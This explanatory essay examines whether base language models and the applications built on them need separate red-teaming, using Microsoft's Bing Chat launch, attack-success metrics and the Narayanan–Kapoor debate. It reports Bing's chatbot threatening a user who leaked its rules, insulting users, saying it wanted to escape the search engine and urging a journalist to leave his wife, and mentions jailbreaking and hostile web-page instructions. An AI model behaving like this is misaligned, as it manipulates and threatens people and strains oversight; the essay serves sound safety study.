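# Whether base models and the applications built on them need separate red-teaming

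## What is tested when a base model or an application is red-teamed?

Red-teaming is the deliberate search for ways an AI system can fail or do harm. A company that builds a product on a language model (a program that produces text by predicting which words come next) must decide whether to red-team the model, the finished product or both. In a case study for the Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* of October 2023, Microsoft said that both need testing more than once, because many risks depend on the product and its safeguards.

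The term "red-teaming" comes from computer security, where a red team plays the attacker against its own organisation. The practice has widened with language models. Microsoft explained in a blog post of August 2023 that its testers look for failures in ordinary use as well as under attack, since a chatbot can produce hateful or false text for someone who meant no harm. In the same post, Microsoft distinguished red-teaming the base model, which is the underlying model that a product runs on, such as OpenAI's GPT-4, from red-teaming the application, which is the product itself with its instructions, data sources, tools, filters and interface. Bing Chat, the search chatbot that Microsoft launched in February 2023, was an application that ran on GPT-4, and the red team targeted the whole search experience.

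### The path of one message

Microsoft's *The new Bing* (2023) gives the example of a Bing Chat user who asks for places to spend an anniversary within a three-hour flight of London Heathrow. Bing searches the web, then gives the model the question together with the recent conversation, text from the top search results and a set of standing instructions. Microsoft called these instructions the metaprompt; they are now usually called the system prompt. One instruction might require answers in the user's own language, while others direct the model to base its answer on the search results.

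Outside the model, classifiers (programs that sort text into categories) also check search queries, prompts and generated replies for harmful content. When a classifier flags something, Bing may withhold the reply, steer the user to another topic or fall back on ordinary search. Replies that pass appear with links to their sources and buttons that suggest what to ask next. Microsoft also limited the number of exchanges in a session because very long chats during the preview had produced replies that were repetitive, unhelpful or wrong in tone.

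A tester who examines the model alone does not test Bing's search results, metaprompt, classifiers, session limit or screen. The test will not reveal the danger of hostile instructions in a web page, because nothing in it fetches web pages. The tester usually works through an application programming interface (API), which lets a developer's program send text to the model and get text back. The test covers the model, including any refusals its developer trained into it, and may also cover a filter run by the company that hosts the API. In a policy statement for the UK's AI Safety Summit of 2023, Microsoft counted the API service as a separate layer between model and application, and reported that it had built content filtering into the service through which it sells access to OpenAI's models.

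Testers can put some of the missing parts back by hand, such as the system prompt, but the evidence so far suggests that this recovers only part of the application's behaviour. In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) sent identical questions to seven versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini through the API and through the consumer chat window. They switched off memory and, where they could, web search and other tools. Across nine sets of test questions, accuracy averaged 3.4 percentage points higher through the API. The widest gap was on a test of sycophancy, which checks whether a model takes the storyteller's side in a moral dispute even after the roles are reversed. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 72.6% on it through the API and 44.2% in the chat window. Scores were sometimes higher in the chat window, as with GPT-5.3 Instant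 on a test of social bias.

The researchers then added publicly circulated copies of the companies' system prompts to the API requests. The average absolute gap fell only from 6.5 points to 6.4, though those copies may have been incomplete or out of date. A larger problem is that the companies do not reveal exactly which model version the API and the application each use, so part of the gap may come from differences between models rather than from the application. Most of the questions also tested knowledge and reasoning, which differs from red-teaming.

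Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, came closer to it. They ran 20-turn conversations in which a second model played a user with delusional or conspiratorial ideas. ChatGPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour, such as flattery and reinforcement of delusions, through the API as in the chat window. For ChatGPT-5 the difference was smaller, with more harmful behaviour in the chat window. An API test therefore does not reliably show more harm, or less, than a test in the chat window. The comparison is weakened because the researchers assumed from OpenAI's documentation that both routes led to the same model, and because results from a single API endpoint reversed between tests two months apart.

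### Two meanings of "base model"

Microsoft uses "base model" for whatever model an application runs on. Its first round of work on GPT-4 tested the "raw model", meaning GPT-4 with no additional mitigations from Microsoft. A mitigation is anything added to reduce harm, such as safety training, a filter, an instruction or a limit on use. Microsoft does not say in its description how far OpenAI had already trained GPT-4 to refuse harmful requests.

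Many researchers use "base model" more narrowly, to mean a model that has learned only to predict text and has not yet been trained to follow instructions or refuse. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers, defines the term this way, as does *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025). In OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the "GPT-4 base model" is likewise the version before reinforcement learning from human feedback, a stage of training that uses human judgements of the model's answers to improve them. So in 2023, two companies working closely together used "base model" in different senses when describing the same model. "Pretrained model" is a clearer name for the narrower sense.

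A pretrained model may treat an instruction as a passage to continue, and it reproduces the patterns of its training data, including toxic and false ones. It has not been trained to refuse, so a tester who gets it to write a threatening letter learns what the model can produce, but not how well safety training holds. If a safety-trained model writes the same letter, the tester has found a gap in that training.

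The model's knowledge may change much less between the two stages. On the multiple-choice parts of a range of exams, OpenAI's pretrained GPT-4 averaged 73.7% and the later version 74.0%. Scores on individual exams sometimes changed more, with the score on a US chemistry olympiad paper rising from 51.7% to 63.3%. A test of a pretrained model can therefore be informative about dangerous knowledge but a poor guide to how the finished model will respond to users.

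People who confuse the two meanings of "base model" can misinterpret red-teaming results. Microsoft uses the term for the model that developers build on. A critic who takes it to mean a pretrained model may dismiss tests of a base model because customers seldom encounter pretrained models, but that objection has little force when the model tested is the one developers build on. Others make the opposite mistake and read a list of alarming outputs from a pretrained model as a description of the version the public can use.

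### Finding failures and counting them

Red-teaming finds kinds of failure, while measurement estimates how often a known failure occurs, using a fixed and sufficiently large set of tests. Microsoft treated the two as separate tasks in its work on Bing. To measure harmful content, its experts wrote templates for conversations that were likely to go wrong, and a program used them to simulate users' conversations with Bing. GPT-4 then labelled the transcripts using guidelines that Microsoft had adapted from those of expert linguists and refined until GPT-4's labels largely agreed with human ones. Microsoft could repeat the measurement whenever the product changed. The examples that red-teamers found became seeds for the larger test sets.

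A red team's own tally of successful attacks is a poor measure of how vulnerable a model is. *A Red Teaming Roadmap Towards System-Level Safety* (Wang, Knight and colleagues, 2025) describes a team that makes one successful attack, stops, and reports a failure rate of 100%. If the team also tries 99 attacks that don't work, it will report 1%, even though the model is equally vulnerable in both cases. Microsoft's *Planning red teaming for large language models (LLMs) and their applications* likewise warns against treating the examples in a red-team report as a measure of how widespread a harm is.

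The boundary has become harder to see as red teams have taken to publishing attack success rates. For *n* attack prompts *P*₁ to *P*ₙ, the simplest version is

(1/*n*) × Σ *J*(*L*(*P*ᵢ; φ))

where *L* is the system under attack, φ is its configuration, including the system prompt, and *J* is a judge that returns 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, treat this number as an estimate of an underlying probability. Two such numbers are worth comparing, they argue, if the underlying probabilities are themselves comparable and if each number is a valid measurement of its own. They liken a bad comparison to a medical study that sets three-year survival under one treatment against two-year survival under another.

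Comparisons of a base model with an application can easily fail this test. Changing φ changes the system, so a success rate measured on a model with an empty system prompt does not estimate the vulnerability of the product that customers use. The success rate also depends on how tries are counted. An attack that works on one try in twenty has a success rate of 5% if each try counts separately, but about 64% if the attacker gets twenty independent tries and needs only one to work. A table that gives 5% for the application and 64% for the model could therefore reflect only this difference in counting.

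### The four test conditions

Microsoft advises product teams that they may need to test both the base model and the application, each before and after mitigations are in place, which gives four conditions. It recommends testing the model through an API and the application, as far as possible, through its real user interface. The mitigations are those of the deployer, the organisation that builds or runs the application, not those of the developer that trained the model.

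| | Without the deployer's mitigations | With the deployer's mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| **Base model** | What harmful output can this model produce? | Which harmful outputs still get past the safety system around the model? |
| **Application** | What new failures appear once search, conversation history and other features are connected? | What harm can an attacker or an ordinary user still cause with the product as it ships? |

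Comparing results across a row isolates the effect of the mitigations, and comparing them down a column isolates the effect of the application. Microsoft described two rounds of testing for Bing Chat that differed in both respects, first GPT-4 without Microsoft's mitigations and then the application with them. If an attack worked only in the first round, those two results alone could not show whether a filter had stopped it or the search results had changed the model's answer. Testers would need results from one of the other two conditions to tell. Wang, Knight and colleagues recommend testing safeguards separately for a related reason, which is that a strong safeguard can hide a weak one, and a filter that catches only what the model already refuses may add no protection.

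In practice, it is hard to define an application without its mitigations, because some components are both mitigations and essential parts of the product. Microsoft listed the use of search results among Bing's mitigations because it grounds answers in existing web pages, but a search chatbot also needs to search the web to function. Similarly, the same system prompt can define what the product does and restrict how it behaves. A team that reports testing an application "without mitigations" has usually had to choose which parts to remove, and the result depends on that choice.

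A model tested "without mitigations" can still have its safety training. Anthropic's 2023 biosecurity work, another case study from the Frontier Model Forum, is an example. Over six months, experts spent more than 150 hours probing whether the company's model could help someone cause biological harm. They used a special interface without the monitoring and enforcement tools on Anthropic's public services, but Anthropic still had to teach them how to jailbreak the model, that is, how to get round its trained refusals. Similarly, a deployer that buys access to a finished model can remove its own filters but normally cannot remove the developer's safety training.

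### Where an application ends

The second row of the table depends on what counts as part of the application. Wang, Knight and colleagues define a model as a trained neural network, and a product as an application that puts the model to some use through an API or a user interface. They define a system as one or more products and the setting in which they run, including monitoring, engineering staff and users. A model and a product can be nearly the same, as when customers use a video-generating model directly through an API, but they differ much more in a financial analysis agent, where the model uses other software to carry out a task.

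A narrow definition of Bing Chat covers only the path of the anniversary question, from the text box to the links under the reply. A red team with that scope can stop once it has obtained a forbidden answer. A wider definition also includes the Microsoft account that each user had to sign in with, which the company required partly so that it could act against people who broke its rules. After obtaining a forbidden answer, a red team with this wider scope still has to find out whether anyone would notice and whether a banned user could open another account.

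## What did Microsoft test before Bing Chat, and what went wrong after launch?

Microsoft red-teamed GPT-4 first and then Bing Chat, but its two published accounts disagree about when the work began. *The new Bing*, last updated in April 2023, dates Microsoft's first exploratory tests of GPT-4 to late summer 2022. In its case study for the Frontier Model Forum's October 2023 issue brief, *What is Red Teaming?*, Microsoft said it learned of GPT-4 in October 2022 and then assembled a team to experiment with it.

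Microsoft executives' recollections fit the earlier date. Jordi Ribas, who ran search and AI at the company, recalled that OpenAI shared the model in the summer of 2022, according to the news report *Microsoft: This is how we integrated ChatGPT-style tech into Bing search*. Brad Smith, the company's president, said Microsoft first saw the technology early that summer. Perhaps a small group worked with OpenAI from the summer and a wider team formed in October, but Microsoft has not explained the difference. The company had the model for five or six months before the February 2023 launch if the earlier date is right, or about four months if the later one is.

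### Testing the model, then the product

More than 20 specialists in law, policy, engineering, research, security and responsible AI (Microsoft's name for its work on limiting harm from its AI systems) took part in the first round. They had no fixed list of risks and tried to find as many kinds of failure as they could. Part of their job was to make GPT-4 produce harmful responses without Microsoft's safeguards in place. The team also gave a small group of national security specialists access to the model and interviewed them about the dangers in their field.

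Microsoft used the results to plan early mitigations for Bing and to choose areas for closer investigation. It says that what it learned with OpenAI also contributed to the model's development. Few deployers get the chance to contribute to a model's development, because most first see the model when it is finished.

OpenAI was running its own tests in the same months. It began recruiting outside experts in August 2022 and eventually had 41, in fields from chemistry and nuclear risk to education and healthcare. These experts tested early versions of GPT-4 and versions with mitigations still in development. OpenAI reported that it had reduced the risk in many of the areas they identified, but some risks remained.

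Microsoft began its second round of testing while it was developing Bing Chat. More than 50 specialists tested the application with its mitigations built in. In weekly sprints, they tested the highest-ranked features and risks, reported their findings, and worked with the teams responsible for measurement and mitigation on next steps. The first round had given them a list of risks to look for, but they also found "a series of new risks", as Microsoft put it in the Frontier Model Forum case study, and the company changed its priorities to investigate them. Microsoft did not name any of these new risks.

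Microsoft's AI red team wrote in an August 2023 blog post that dozens of security and responsible AI experts spent hundreds of hours probing the new Bing before release. If that is the total for the whole team, it is not large, since 50 people sharing 900 hours would have had 18 hours each. Microsoft also had stress-testers who looked for weaknesses without playing the attacker, so the plan provided for ordinary use, at least on paper.

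### Complaints from India

During these months, members of the public in India were already using a Microsoft chatbot code-named Sydney. On 23 November 2022, a week before OpenAI launched ChatGPT, one of them complained about it on Microsoft's support forum. *'You are irrelevant and doomed'* (Mollman, 2023), published in Fortune, recounted the exchange. The user compared Sydney with a robot called Sofia, and the replies turned rude. When the user threatened to report the chatbot, it replied that nobody would listen and that the user was "irrelevant and doomed". The software developer Simon Willison, in *This AI chatbot "Sidney" is misbehaving*, quoted another line from the thread: "I am perfect and superior."

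A second user wrote on the forum that Microsoft should remove the bot or fix it completely. The customer service representative who answered did not seem to know which product the complaint was about, according to *Early testers reported problems with Microsoft's rogue chatbot 'Sydney'* (Matsakis, 2023), an article on the news site Semafor. Mollman could not independently confirm that the replies in the thread were authentic, though they closely resemble those people received from Bing three months later.

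When journalists found the thread in February 2023, Microsoft replied that Sydney was an old code name for a chat feature it had begun testing in India in late 2020, using "earlier models". It added that the lessons from those tests had informed its work on the new Bing. A reader would naturally conclude that the complaints were about older technology.

That reply turned out to be incomplete. In June 2024, the New York Times reported an allegation by Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on governance at OpenAI (Roose, 2024). Kokotajlo said he had been told that Microsoft tested a new version of Bing in India in 2022 without the approval of the Deployment Safety Board, and some OpenAI employees believed that this version contained the unreleased GPT-4. The board was a joint body of the two companies. Microsoft said in its policy statement for the UK's AI Safety Summit that the companies had established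 the board's processes in 2021 to review powerful models before release.

Frank Shaw, a Microsoft spokesman, at first denied that the India tests had used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model. The early version of the article republished by the NZ Herald still contains that denial, uncorrected. After publication, Shaw reversed his denial and said Bing had run "a small flight", meaning a trial on a limited share of its traffic, that took some results from an early form of GPT-4. He confirmed that the board had not reviewed the trial beforehand and said the board approved it later.

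Shaw's correction does not establish which model insulted the user in November. The trial was small, only some of the results came from the early GPT-4, and Shaw gave no dates that would link the trial to the forum thread. If an older model wrote those replies, two different models behaved in much the same way inside Microsoft's chatbot, which would suggest a problem in the application or a weakness that many chat models share. If the early GPT-4 wrote them, Microsoft had a sample of its new model's behaviour in live use more than two months before the launch. Either way, an ordinary user had encountered the failure in a working product and reported it to the company in writing.

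Some people at OpenAI did hear about the trial. According to Kokotajlo, the safety board learned of it from reports that Bing was acting strangely towards users, and did nothing to stop Microsoft from releasing the product more widely. In a New Yorker investigation quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *OpenAI #16* (2026), Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz report that an OpenAI employee asked a member of OpenAI's board of directors whether she knew about "the breach" in India. Sam Altman, the chief executive, had not mentioned it in many hours of briefings. Jacob Hilton, then a researcher at OpenAI, told the magazine that it "just was kind of completely ignored". Farrow and Marantz describe the model as an early version of ChatGPT, whereas Shaw connected it with GPT-4.

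### February 2023

Microsoft released the new Bing as a limited preview with a waiting list. A little over a week later, Microsoft's blog post *The new Bing & Edge* reported testers in more than 169 countries and a "thumbs up" on 71% of rated answers, but there were problems with the chat feature.

One early case involved Marvin von Hagen, who had published the chatbot's confidential rules on Twitter. In examples that Mowshowitz collected in *AI #1* (2023), Bing's replies described him as a potential threat and included the line "My rules are more important than not harming you". The replies also referred to his tweets, which he wrote after Microsoft had built the product. GPT-4 could hardly have learned about them in training, so Bing had presumably found them by searching the web. A tester working with GPT-4 alone could not have had this conversation without thinking to paste in the tweets.

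Roose's own conversation with Bing reached the front page of the New York Times. He chatted with it for two hours one evening, and it called itself Sydney, wrote that it wanted to escape from the search engine and told him it loved him. It also tried to persuade him that he was unhappy in his marriage and should leave his wife. Fortune (2023) reported that Roose came away "deeply unsettled". He prompted these replies just by continuing to talk about something other than search, without using a hostile web page or a leaked document.

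In its blog post, Microsoft gave two reasons for the replies. In sessions of 15 or more questions, the model could lose track of which question it was answering. It also sometimes picked up the tone of the user's messages, which could produce a style Microsoft had not intended. The company thought most people would never encounter this, since it took a great deal of prompting. It also said people were using the chat for social entertainment and for "general discovery of the world", a use it "didn't fully envision". A few sessions had lasted two hours.

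Microsoft then capped conversations, at first to five turns (a turn is one question and its reply), according to Windows Central's *Microsoft rolled out its deranged Bing Chat AI in India*. Bing also began replying that it preferred not to continue the conversation when users asked about its feelings or about Sydney. Microsoft later relaxed the limits as its updates made strange replies less common, MobileSyrup reported.

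The cap was a change to the application, but it doesn't show that the application was at fault. Ending sessions after five questions would have cut off failures that emerged over 15 questions, whatever had caused them. Microsoft's own explanation is mostly about the model. A tester can ask a bare model 15 questions in a row through an API, and because the model predicts text, it may well continue in the tone of the conversation so far. Bing Chat added live search results, the metaprompt, and users who treated a search engine as a companion. Chatbots with quite different designs have since failed in long conversations too.

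### The GPT-4 inside Bing

Bing Chat ran on a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI had not yet released. In June 2023 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had warned Microsoft early that year about using it in Bing. TheWrap's *Microsoft Ignored OpenAI's Warnings of Fast-Tracking AI Tech Into Bing (Report)* says OpenAI advised Microsoft to slow down because an inadequately trained version could give users bizarre responses. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly warned Microsoft about rushing GPT-4 integration into Bing* gives the same account and says the concern was adding GPT-4 "without further training". Microsoft told TheWrap that it did not comment on rumours or speculation. The Journal relied on unnamed sources, so the warning is plausible but unconfirmed.

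If the report is right, much of the Sydney episode may have been a failure of the model. OpenAI used human feedback to refine GPT-4 before releasing it in March 2023, and the version that Microsoft launched in February may have had less of this training or a different kind. Microsoft has said that it worked with GPT-4 for months to develop its own "customized set of capabilities and techniques", but it has not said how its version's training compared with the public version's. Some outside observers inferred from Bing's repetitive and combative replies that the model had received no reinforcement learning from human feedback. Others describe Microsoft hiring hundreds of workers to compare pairs of answers from its version, a standard way to do that kind of training. It is unclear how much of this work was complete by February.

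Microsoft has not published a controlled comparison that could separate these explanations. In such a comparison, testers would take the exact model that Bing used in February and run scripted 20-question conversations on it through an API, some friendly and some provocative. They would repeat the conversations with Bing's metaprompt added, and again with search connected. Finally, they would keep the product the same but replace the model with the March version of GPT-4. Hostile replies from the bare model would show that the application was not needed to produce them. If the replies appeared only after the testers connected search, the application would be the likelier cause. If they disappeared with the March model, the likelier cause would be the difference in training.

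### Does the case support Microsoft's conclusion?

In the Frontier Model Forum case study, Microsoft wrote that its work on Bing Chat had shown "the need for testing both base model and downstream applications iteratively". It valued open-ended testing of the base model, GPT-4, because this showed the team where the model could fail and what to watch for in products. It wrote that red-teaming applications with their mitigations in place "is necessary" because "many risks are context and application dependent".

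The case study itself is fairly weak evidence for separate red-teaming. Microsoft's testers found new risks in the second round, but besides having a different target, that round had more than twice as many people, a weekly routine and a starting list of where to look. Fifty people who spent the same number of weeks on the base model might also have found risks that the first 20 had missed. Because Microsoft did not name the new risks, readers cannot check whether any of them depended on search, the metaprompt or some other part of Bing.

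Microsoft was also describing its own work, in a brief from an industry body it belongs to, eight months after a launch that had embarrassed it. The case study does not mention the February conversations. A reader who knew only that document would think the second round had caught what the first missed, and that the product then shipped without much incident.

The launch is better evidence for testing applications than anything in the case study, because users published what they saw and Microsoft confirmed the general pattern. Von Hagen's exchange depended on live search results, which only the application had. Hostile instructions hidden in web pages exploited the same connection to the web, as the discussion of retrieval explains. Roose's conversation is more ambiguous. A patient tester might have drawn similar replies from the model alone, but would have needed a reason to spend two hours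 talking to it about love and the model's secret wishes. People had that reason once Microsoft gave them a chat window. Realistic testing of the application would have meant letting people use it as they normally use a chatbot, including for things unrelated to search.

Microsoft described "numerous rounds" of application-level red-teaming before the preview, and it tested the application with ordinary users in mind as well as attackers. Together with the base-model testing, this covered both of the levels that the company recommends, but it did not prevent the failure. That is consistent with Microsoft's conclusion, since the company claimed that testing both levels was necessary, not that it was sufficient. Still, an organisation can follow the advice and miss an important kind of use. Bing Chat's testers needed to cover long, aimless and emotional sessions, which a rule about which level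 to test does not specify.

OpenAI's reported warning gives some support to the other half of the conclusion, that the base model needs its own round of red-teaming. If OpenAI did say that the model needed more training, then people who knew the model foresaw the general kind of problem before the public launch. Microsoft's first round may have found similar signs, but the company has published no example of a risk that testers found in the model and would have missed in Bing.

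### Missed, or known and accepted?

Red-teaming cannot help much if the people who decide on a launch already know about a failure and go ahead anyway. The evidence is mixed on whether this happened with Bing Chat.

Several Microsoft executives said the behaviour surprised them. Mikhail Parakhin, who ran advertising and web services, tweeted that Sydney had run in several markets for a year with "literally zero negative feedback of this type". Matsakis reported that he later conceded his team had apparently missed some cases. Microsoft wrote in *The new Bing* that it learned during the preview what very long sessions could do. Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer, told Roose that such things "would be impossible to discover in the lab".

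Scott's claim is hard to accept as it stands. Long conversations are easy to stage, and a user in India had already reported the same sort of reply from a live trial. The testers' chance of seeing such a reply depended on how rare it was. Suppose, for illustration, that one two-hour session in a hundred turned hostile. A team that ran 250 sessions, or 500 hours of testing, would have had a 92% chance of seeing at least one hostile session. At one session in a thousand, the chance would have been only 22%. Microsoft has published neither the true rate nor the number of long sessions its testers held. A preview with users in more than 169 countries could have exposed even a rare failure within days.

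Other evidence suggests that Microsoft expected some trouble and was willing to accept it. In 2016, it had taken its Twitter chatbot Tay offline less than 24 hours after release because users had provoked it into racist posts. Mollman noted that Scott said Tay had pushed the company to solve such problems. Yusuf Mehdi, the vice president for consumer marketing, told the news site Axios in February 2023 that "You can't build the perfect product in a lab". The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights later quoted his remark in *Turmoil at OpenAI Points to Dangers of Testing Generative Artificial Intelligence*. In *The new Bing*, Microsoft listed the preview among its mitigations, reasoning that a limited release would show how people misused the product before everyone had it. According to Shaw, a predecessor of the safety board had reviewed and approved the launch.

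Microsoft probably accepted a general risk of odd replies but failed to anticipate this particular pattern. Otherwise, it is hard to explain why the company launched without a cap on session length, a simple measure that it introduced within days of the bad publicity. But awareness of the problem varied within the company. A support representative had seen the complaint from India without recognising the product, and members of a joint safety board had reportedly heard that Bing was behaving strangely, while the executive in charge believed that there had been no complaints. Microsoft has not said whether its red team ever received the reports from India, which would have given the team an obvious conversation to try to reproduce in its weekly sprints.

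## Why would a model's risks depend on the application?

Microsoft's case study of Bing Chat states in a single clause, without arguing for it, that many risks depend on the context and the application. Written out in full, the argument runs like this:

1. How much harm an answer does depends on who asked for it, what they use it for, what the system can do and what stands in the way.
2. The application largely settles these matters, because it has its own users, purposes, tools and safeguards.
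3. A test of the model alone leaves them out, or replaces them with the tester's guesses.
4. A test of the model alone therefore cannot establish how much harm an application will do.

### When the same answer does different harm

There is some experimental evidence that the harm a model's answer can do depends on who asked. Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025), in *Safe for Whom?*, collected answers from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to questions about health and personal finance. OpenAI's o3 scored each answer for safety from 1 to 7, once for a generic user and once for a specific person whose circumstances it was given. Professionals with experience in healthcare or financial advice had invented these people, some of them secure and others with several problems at once, such as debt, chronic illness and isolation.

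The answers scored about 5 for a generic user, which the scale defines as safe. The same answers scored about 3, or somewhat unsafe, for highly vulnerable users and 5 to 6 for the least vulnerable. Only the judge's information changed, so the models that gave the advice cannot have caused the drop. The judge could have caused part of it, since a model that has just read about someone's illness and debts may rate almost any advice as unsafe. The researchers did not check o3's scores against those of human experts, and they are more confident in the direction of the effect than in its size.

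In a second experiment, Kempermann and colleagues tested whether users could solve this problem by describing themselves. They added one, three or five personal facts to each question, chosen either by asking professionals what mattered for safe advice or by asking regular chatbot users what they would be likely to mention. Neither set of facts fully closed the gap. A debt charity that builds a chatbot knows that its clients owe money, so its testers can invent suitable users, but someone who tests the model alone does not know whether its advice will reach debtors or fund managers.

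What the system can do matters as well. Wang, Knight and colleagues give the example of an agent (a model that acts through tools) that saves a user's password in a web browser. This is convenient on the user's own computer, but on a public one the same action lets the next person into the account. They also point out that many harmful projects need a long series of requests. If a small group of users makes most of those requests, a company that detects and bans them can prevent much of the harm, even when the model would have answered every question.

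### An application's harm rate

A simple formula separates what a model test can measure from what it cannot. Divide the requests that an application receives into kinds, and for each kind *k* let *p*ₖ be its share of all requests, *q*ₖ the rate at which the model answers it harmfully in that setting, and *m*ₖ the share of those harmful answers that the filter misses. Then

harm rate = Σ (*p*ₖ × *q*ₖ × *m*ₖ)

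Suppose, to take an invented example, that a model gives a harmful answer to 2% of questions about doses of medicine. One company uses it in a coding assistant, where such questions are 1 in 100,000 requests, and a health service uses it in a chatbot, where they are 1 in 20. Leaving aside all other kinds of request, the results are:

| Application | Dosage questions | Harmful answers to them | Missed by filter | Harm rate | Per 10 million requests |
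|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding assistant, no filter | 1 in 100,000 | 2% | 100% | 0.00002% | 2 |
| Health service, no filter | 1 in 20 | 2% | 100% | 0.1% | 10,000 |
| Health service, with filter | 1 in 20 | 2% | 10% | 0.01% | 1,000 |

A red team that tested only the model would give both companies the same list of bad answers. The coding company could reasonably treat them as a minor problem, but the health service would give 5,000 times as many harmful answers for the same number of requests, and 500 times as many even with a filter that catches 90% of them.

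This example supports red-teaming applications less than it appears to. The model's error rate is 2% in both products, so testers could have filled in the table without red-teaming either one, using a test of the model, a record of what users ask and a separate test of the filter. They need the application itself if *q*ₖ changes with the setting, for instance if the system prompt, retrieved documents or tools alter the model's answers. They also need it to discover kinds of request that nobody has thought to include. A missing kind counts as zero in the sum, which is effectively what happened to long, emotional conversations when Microsoft planned a search engine.

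The filter's 90% catch rate also has to hold for this model's harmful answers. A supplier might instead have measured it on blatantly dangerous advice that the model would never give. The filter could then miss nearly all the subtle dosage errors the model does make, and the health service's true rate would stay close to 0.1%.

The formula suits ordinary use better than attacks. Once somebody publishes a working jailbreak, more people try it because it works, so *p*ₖ rises with *q*ₖ. The formula also counts every harmful answer equally, whereas Wang, Knight and colleagues note that one set of instructions for a biological weapon may matter more than a hundred minor violations. A deployer can correct this by multiplying each term by a weight for severity. For harm that builds up over a long conversation, such as Roose's two hours with Bing, the formula should count whole sessions instead of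 single answers.

### Is safety a property of the model?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2024) took the argument from context further than Microsoft did. In *AI safety is not a model property*, they wrote that, with a few exceptions, nobody can answer a question about AI safety by examining a model alone.

One of their examples is phishing, in which a criminal's email tricks the reader into opening a harmful link or attachment. In their own small tests, they found that language models could use public information to write persuasive phishing emails for particular people. Yet such an email may say only that a project deadline is close and that the recipient should open the attached file. The danger is in the attachment, which the model is not given. The only sure way to make a model refuse to write phishing emails is to make it refuse to write any emails, which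 would also prevent a marketing department or a manager with a real deadline from using it to write theirs.

The model cannot distinguish a request for the phishing email from a request for the honest reminder, so safety training can only make it write fewer of both. Email scanners and lists of dangerous web addresses can tell the two emails apart because they examine the link or the attachment. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore wanted most defences against misuse to sit outside the model, at the points where attackers use its output.

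They made the same argument about disinformation and biological weapons. Someone who wants to mislead the public can ask a model for accurate summaries of news stories and add the misleading context afterwards. A would-be bioterrorist would mostly ask about ordinary biological engineering, so the only way to ensure that a model gives no help is to have it refuse the whole subject. The biological example is weaker than the phishing one because it relies partly on their judgement that information about pathogens is easy to find and the laboratory work is the hard part. They accepted that AI might help with the laboratory work too, and the more it can help, the more it matters what the model can and will explain.

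Their claim is narrower than the essay's title suggests. It is mainly about misuse, and they thought it applied less strongly to bias, accidents and prompt injection (text planted in a document or web page that the model treats as an instruction). They did not cover people's overreliance on bad medical or legal advice, but said that studying models made sense for that problem. The dosage example is a problem of that kind. An answer that gives a dose poisonous to any adult is wrong in every application, but applications differ in how often people ask and whether anything catches the mistake.

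Even for misuse, they made exceptions for content that is harmful however it is used, such as sexual images of children, and for memorised copyrighted text. They had also listed intimate images of people who had not consented, but withdrew that example after a reader objected that a model cannot tell whether someone consented. They still thought it worthwhile for a developer to block all nudes, since honest users would lose much less from that than from a ban on emails. This correction somewhat weakens their general case, because it shows that a safeguard in the model can be worthwhile even when the model doesn't know the context, provided that refusing everyone does little harm to honest users.

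OpenAI has since tried to rely less on guesses about the user's intentions. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) describe the older training, which taught a model either to comply fully or to refuse outright, as brittle when users hide their purpose. It works especially badly in biology and computer security, where a general answer may be safe while a detailed one helps an attacker. Their alternative focuses training on whether the output is safe. This should help when a less detailed answer is still useful to an honest user, but it cannot do much about phishing, where the harmful email and the harmless one may be identical.

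Narayanan and Kapoor wanted to keep red-teaming but change its purpose. They saw no point in asking whether people can misuse a model, since the answer is always yes. They thought red teams should instead warn defenders early when the best models make new kinds of attack possible. Their example is an automated attack that gathers personal details from social media, writes a phishing email, takes over an account, copies its contents and hides the traces.

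To find out what an attacker could do with a model, testers would have to build the attacker's software around it and test that application. Microsoft's red-teaming of Bing Chat, however thorough, could not have covered this, because a criminal with access to GPT-4 does not need to go through Bing. If a model's risks depend on the application, then testing for misuse has to cover more than the deployer's own product.

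### O'Keefe's reply

In May 2024 Cullen O'Keefe, director of research at the Institute for Law & AI, replied to Narayanan and Kapoor with *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, published in his newsletter, *Jural Networks*. He said they had made some important points and some incorrect ones. He argued that some safety measures make sense in the model and others in the system or the setting around it. In his view, deciding between them takes skill and care, and blanket statements that exclude either are unhelpful.

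The two essays disagree less than their titles suggest, partly because they use "model property" in different senses. Narayanan and Kapoor asked whether anyone can judge safety from the model alone, while O'Keefe asked whether it ever makes sense to build a safeguard into the model. A developer can sensibly train a model to refuse requests for nerve agent recipes and still not know how safe a particular product built on it will be. Narayanan and Kapoor also listed exceptions to their claim and said that red-teaming and aligning models were not useless. The essays still differ on where to start when defending against misuse, since Narayanan and Kapoor would look outside the model first and O'Keefe would decide case by case.

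Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, support O'Keefe's argument. *Tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, an essay on the biological risks of such models, explains that a safeguard has to be inside the weights because a bad actor can extract them from any software wrapped around them. But the same person can then train the model further to erode the safeguard, so the public may still need the defences outside the model that Narayanan and Kapoor favoured.

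Safety can also belong to a model when the model lacks a dangerous ability. If it cannot give useful help with some dangerous task in any setting, *q*ₖ is zero for that task, and the harm rate stays at zero however many people ask and however poor the filter is. Showing that this holds in every setting is difficult, because an application may use a search engine to supply knowledge that the model lacked in the test.

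### Testing a product against its own rules

Applications also differ in what counts as a failure. Wang, Knight and colleagues note that a product that helps aspiring novelists think of stories may need to write about crime, hatred and sex, while one that teaches mathematics to children does not. They argue that a red team should put the product's safety specification, a statement of what the product should and should not do, ahead of general ethical principles. The team then needs a specific goal, a defined task and a way to tell whether an attack has succeeded. If the product has no published specification, they advise testers to infer a plausible one from the developer's stated aims or common industry practice.

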